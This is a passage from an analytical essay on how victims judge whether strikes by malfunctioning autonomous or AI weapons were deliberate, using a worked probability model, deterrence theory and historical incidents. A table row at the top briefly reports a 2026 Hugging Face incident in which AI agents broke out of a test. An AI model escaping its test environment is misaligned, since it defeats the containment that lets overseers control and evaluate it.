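| Hugging Face, 2026 (the company) | AI agents broke out of a test | Somebody attacking with AI | Stolen credentials | Two American companies | After nine days | Closed the breach, told the police |

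Only the Soviet commanders and the F-16 pilot fired at people. Both had very little time and thought the danger was still there. The airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace, and the radar seemed about to guide a missile at the pilot. Most of the other victims decided how to respond after the event, and no government that had a day to think openly used force against the side it blamed.

Neither the damage nor the victim's belief about intent explains why some retaliated and others held back. The Soviets shot down the airliner though it had harmed nobody, while Iran lost 290 people and went to court. American, Iranian, Chinese and Polish leaders all called an incident deliberate and then held back. Restraint didn't require a convincing explanation either. Only Latvia and Hugging Face readily accepted one, and both were on good terms with the owner.

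The governments that held back had more in common in what they risked by fighting. Iran was too weak to take on the US Navy, Poland faced a nuclear power, and China would have risked a war with one over three deaths. So in these cases, the victim's belief about intent seems to have mattered less than how much time it had and what it stood to lose. That weakens the argument for predictable weapons, but ten well-documented incidents are not a fair sample. None of them involved the situation that most worries analysts, in which a machine kills soldiers from a neighbour of similar strength.

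### When fewer malfunctions bring more retaliation

Suppose that a victim does act on its belief about intent. All the figures in this calculation are invented. In any period, a rival has a 1 per cent chance of striking deliberately. The victim sees the strike but not its cause, and it retaliates if it thinks the strike is more than 60 per cent likely to have been deliberate. That likelihood is

chance of a deliberate strike ÷ (chance of a deliberate strike + chance of a malfunction).

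If the rival attacks deliberately in 1 per cent of periods and its weapons malfunction in 4 per cent, the likelihood that a strike is deliberate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent, and the victim holds back. If the rival cuts malfunctions to 0.6 per cent, the likelihood rises to 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5 per cent. The victim then retaliates after every strike, so mistaken retaliations rise from none to 0.6 per cent of periods. If the rival cuts malfunctions further, to 0.1 per cent, the likelihood reaches 91 per cent. The victim still retaliates after every malfunction, but mistaken retaliations fall to 0.1 per cent of periods.

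The victim's behaviour changes when malfunctions become less than two-thirds as common as deliberate strikes, which here means a malfunction rate below 0.67 per cent. Reducing the rate to just below this threshold gives the worst result, and any further reduction helps.

The table adds two variations. In one, there is a crisis and the chance of a deliberate strike is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In the other, relations are calm and the owner usually offers good evidence after a malfunction.

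| | Malfunctions 4% | Malfunctions 0.6% | Malfunctions 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: likelihood that a strike was deliberate | 20% | 62.5% | 91% |
| Calm: mistaken retaliations | 0 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crisis: likelihood that a strike was deliberate | 71% | 94% | 99% |
| Crisis: mistaken retaliations | 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Calm, with evidence from the owner: mistaken retaliations | 0.4% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

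In a crisis, the victim expects an attack and won't put a strike down to malfunction, even if the rival's weapons are known to be unreliable. Every improvement in reliability therefore reduces the risk of mistaken retaliation. Pakistan would have been in this position if the stray Indian missile had landed during the fighting of May 2025.

The evidence in the last row is the kind that a sealed record or a grounded fleet might supply. Suppose the owner produces it after 90 per cent of malfunctions but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, which makes it nine times as likely after a malfunction. At 0.6 per cent malfunctions, the odds that the attack was deliberate start at 1.67 to 1. Dividing by nine gives 0.19 to 1, a likelihood of about 16 per cent, and the victim holds back. Even at 0.1 per cent malfunctions, the evidence lowers the likelihood from 91 to 53 per cent, just low enough for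 the victim to hold back.

However, if owners usually explain their malfunctions, a missing explanation makes the victim suspect an attack. After one malfunction in ten the owner has no evidence to show, perhaps because the records burned with the weapon, and the odds of intent rise ninefold. For the rival with 4 per cent malfunctions, that raises the likelihood of intent from 20 to 69 per cent. The victim, which would otherwise excuse all of this rival's malfunctions, now retaliates for the unexplained ones. An owner that has not yet traced a strike to its own software, as OpenAI had not for a week in July 2026, would look just as guilty.

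The victim's 60 per cent threshold matters as much as the malfunction rate. A government that can absorb a strike and respond next week might require 95 per cent confidence that the strike was deliberate, and in calm times it would retaliate for none of these malfunctions. A government that fears losing its forces might retaliate at 15 per cent, and so respond to all of them. In that case, the rival with unreliable weapons would be the most dangerous.

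In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) makes a similar distinction between forces prone to accidents and forces prone to accidental war. His example is keeping some nuclear bombers in the air at all times. Even if this caused more accidents, it could make an accidental war less likely, because a country whose bombers were safe from surprise attack could take a few minutes to check what had happened. Its enemy would know this and be less nervous. A state that worries about a rival's malfunctions can therefore reduce the danger by protecting its own forces, without waiting for the rival to make its weapons more reliable.

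### How malfunctions hide real attacks

With malfunctions at 4 per cent in calm times, the victim makes no mistaken retaliations because it never retaliates, even against deliberate strikes. A rival that noticed this could pass off attacks as accidents, and it could pass off more of them the less reliable its weapons were. With malfunctions at 4 per cent, it could strike deliberately in almost 6 per cent of periods before the likelihood of intent passed 60 per cent (6 ÷ 10). With malfunctions at 0.6 per cent, the limit would be 0.9 per cent of periods, and with malfunctions at 0.1 per cent, it would be 0.15 per cent.

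The Stuxnet computer worm made centrifuges fail at Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use the case to introduce a mathematical model of deterrence in which the victim cannot be sure who attacked it, or whether anyone did.

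In the model, several possible attackers face one defender. At most one gets the chance to attack, and it attacks if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the incident, such as the location of a server or the style of the code. It can make three kinds of mistake. In a false alarm it perceives an attack that nobody made, in a detection failure it misses a real one, and in a misidentification it blames the wrong attacker.

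In the model, a threshold like 60 per cent depends on how much the defender benefits from punishing a guilty suspect, on a scale where the loss from punishing an innocent one is 1. The defender retaliates if this benefit is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent, so a benefit of 0.4 gives a threshold of 60 per cent. A government under heavy pressure to respond benefits more from punishing a guilty suspect, so its threshold is lower.

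The model does not include malfunctions, but they fit best as false alarms, because the defender sees signs of an attack that nobody chose to make. If malfunctions are treated this way and there is only one possible attacker, the formula gives almost the same beliefs as the calculation above, with 20.2 per cent instead of 20 at the highest malfunction rate. One difference is that a false alarm in the model does no damage, whereas a malfunctioning drone can sink a ship.

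Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence. Their attackers adjust to the defender's behaviour, whereas the rival in the calculation strikes in 1 per cent of periods whatever the victim does. Suppose instead that the rival chooses how often to strike, and that a strike gains it 30 per cent of what retaliation would cost it. If the victim never retaliated, the rival would strike at every opportunity. If the victim always retaliated, the rival would stop, and the victim would be punishing only malfunctions. In equilibrium, the rival strikes just often enough to keep the victim at its threshold, and the victim retaliates against about 30 per cent of strikes, which makes striking barely worthwhile.

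The rate of mistaken retaliation is then about 30 per cent of the malfunction rate. It falls from about 1.2 per cent of periods to 0.18 and then 0.03 per cent as the weapons improve, so reliability helps at every step. Real governments probably respond to each other's behaviour, but less precisely than this. The harmful middle range is therefore most plausible when the rival's deliberate strikes depend little on how the victim reacts.

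In the full model, when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack more too. Suppose, in a simpler case, that a strike could have come from either of two states. Each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so the victim punishes neither. If one becomes four times as aggressive, the likelihoods become 80 and 20 per cent, and the victim blames that state for every strike. The other can then attack with little fear of punishment.

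American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it hacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, to cast suspicion on North Korea. Baliga and colleagues expect attackers to imitate states that are already aggressive, and states whose attacks are easy to detect and trace. If a state's drones often stray over a border, someone who captured a few of them might use them to disguise an attack in the same way. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes catalytic escalation, in which a third party disguises a cyberattack on a country's nuclear command system and the victim takes it for the start of a rival's first strike.

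A victim's prior suspicions can also mislead it, even if no one is trying to deceive it. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, the US Defense Department found intruders taking sensitive data from military networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

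In the model, some improvements in attribution can weaken deterrence, either because the defender detects more attacks that are hard to attribute or because it insists on too much certainty. The defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, but the best policy may be to retaliate less after the most ambiguous attacks. A government could apply this to autonomous weapons by announcing that it would demand evidence after a single unexplained strike on an uncrewed craft but respond more firmly to a strike that killed people. The model is less helpful on how far to go, because it ends once the defender has retaliated. In it, a mistaken retaliation does a fixed amount of harm and cannot grow into a war.

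### Whether wars start by accident

Some scholars would doubt that mistaken retaliation matters much at any level of reliability, because they think wars do not start by accident. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that leaders often do not intend a war to be as long or bloody as it becomes, but they do intend to fight. Evan Luard surveyed wars since 1400 in *War in International Society* (1986) and could not find one that neither side had meant to start. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that even before the First World War, which many people regard as the great exception, leaders understood that mobilising their armies meant war and did not simply lose control of events.

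Quackenbush (2023) agrees that the war of 1914 began with deliberate choices, and asks what the lack of accidental wars means for theories that assume they happen. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) worry about autonomous weapons, but they also know of no accidental war. They write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation.

Pottinger and Turpin (2024), two former White House officials, apply the objection to Taiwan policy in their discussion of the "accidental war fallacy." They argue that unless Taipei and Washington accept that accidents do not cause wars, the two governments may act so tentatively that they look weak and undermine deterrence.

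Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a war began with a mistaken retaliation, Luard would count it as intended, since the government that retaliated meant to use force. His survey therefore can't rule out that a government went to war because it had misread an accident. Schelling had already combined the two positions in 1960, when he wrote that decisions rather than accidents cause wars, but that an accident can trigger a decision. He concluded that governments had to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

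The United States has twice used force after an incident that was probably not an attack. In February 1898 the battleship USS Maine exploded in Havana harbour, killing about 260 men. A naval court blamed a mine, and by the end of April the United States was at war with Spain. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship. On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported torpedo attacks by North Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson ordered airstrikes within hours, and Congress soon gave him the authority he used to wage the Vietnam War. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that no attack took place that night.

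In both cases, the mistake was not the only reason the United States fought. Many Americans already wanted to fight Spain over Cuba, and Johnson's officials had been preparing to widen the war in Vietnam. North Vietnamese boats really had attacked one of the destroyers two days earlier, which made the false report easier to believe. Still, both cases fit the pattern in the table's ten incidents. The United States was far stronger than Spain or North Vietnam, so its leaders could expect to win, while most of the governments that held back risked heavy losses.

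Scott Sagan argues that luck played a large part in the record that others find reassuring. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched American nuclear history for near misses. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, and nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway before an officer drove out and stopped them.

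The record is also too short to prove that accidents are safe. If each of the ten incidents in the table had carried a 10 per cent risk of war, there would still have been a 35 per cent chance that none led to war. Even with a 26 per cent risk each, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of no war. The overall risk also rises if the number of incidents grows. If each carries a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one war is about 10 per cent over ten incidents and 63 per cent over a hundred.

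An accident alone will not start a war, so Blainey and the others give good reason not to treat every drone collision as a near-catastrophe. What follows a collision depends on the circumstances, which the National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* compares to gasoline, with the collision as the match.

### Caution, and what victims believe about the machines

If AI weapons seem risky, leaders might handle them more carefully, which would reduce malfunctions without any improvement in the technology. Horowitz (2026) presents both this argument and a more pessimistic one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Militaries want weapons that work, so they test them. Commanders dislike handing over control, and political leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not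 let AI make the key decisions about using nuclear weapons.

Horowitz says there is hardly any evidence yet to decide between the two views. He writes mainly about nuclear forces, where the reasons for caution are strongest. They are weaker for cheap conventional weapons such as the Zaporizhzhia drone, which nobody could call off. He also expects some governments to take more risks than others. Those that fear losing their ability to hit back, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, have more reason to automate, as do autocrats who distrust their own soldiers. In the calculation, a jumpy victim was the most likely to retaliate after a malfunction. Rivals may therefore be least cautious where a malfunction is most likely to lead to retaliation.

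Leaders who want to avoid a fight can use a possible malfunction as an excuse not to retaliate. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines a Russian air defence battery shooting down a Turkish jet and the Russian military suggesting that its software malfunctioned. Nobody can check this claim, but the United States could accept it to avoid a war it does not want. In another scenario, an American drone fires on a Chinese radar, and the clash destroys both machines and their records. Each government accuses the other and the fighting spreads. The cause is equally uncertain in both scenarios, so doubt about a malfunction may help only governments that already want to avoid a war.

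Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough about a system to field it before it is reliable. The danger is lower if the technology improves slowly, because militaries don't use it, or quickly, because it soon becomes dependable. Greater reliability also encourages wider use. A rival that cuts each weapon's malfunction rate to a tenth and then deploys ten times as many weapons will have as many malfunctions as before.

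He divides the adoption of a technology into three periods. Users first trust it too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and with experience their expectations come to match its performance. He applies this to the militaries that own the systems, but the victim's expectations matter at least as much, because the victim judges a strike by how often it *believes* the rival's weapons malfunction.

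Suppose that a victim is impressed by its rival's technology and puts the malfunction rate at 0.1 per cent when it is really 4 per cent. It will think each strike 91 per cent likely to be deliberate and retaliate after every malfunction, so it will retaliate by mistake in 4 per cent of periods. That equals the worst result in the crisis, even though relations are calm. China may have overrated American targeting in this way after the Belgrade bombing. A victim that underrates the reliability of its rival's weapons will instead dismiss a real attack as a malfunction.

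A state could correct its rival's estimate of its weapons' reliability by publishing how often they fail, but secrecy usually discourages that, and the state may prefer to look formidable. It also can't promise perfect predictability because, as Leys points out, a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one. The rival therefore has to rely on experience. By late 2026 Latvians had seen enough stray Ukrainian drones to know roughly what one looked like. Governments have little comparable experience of each other's autonomous boats and aircraft, and may have to judge them for the first time after a strike.
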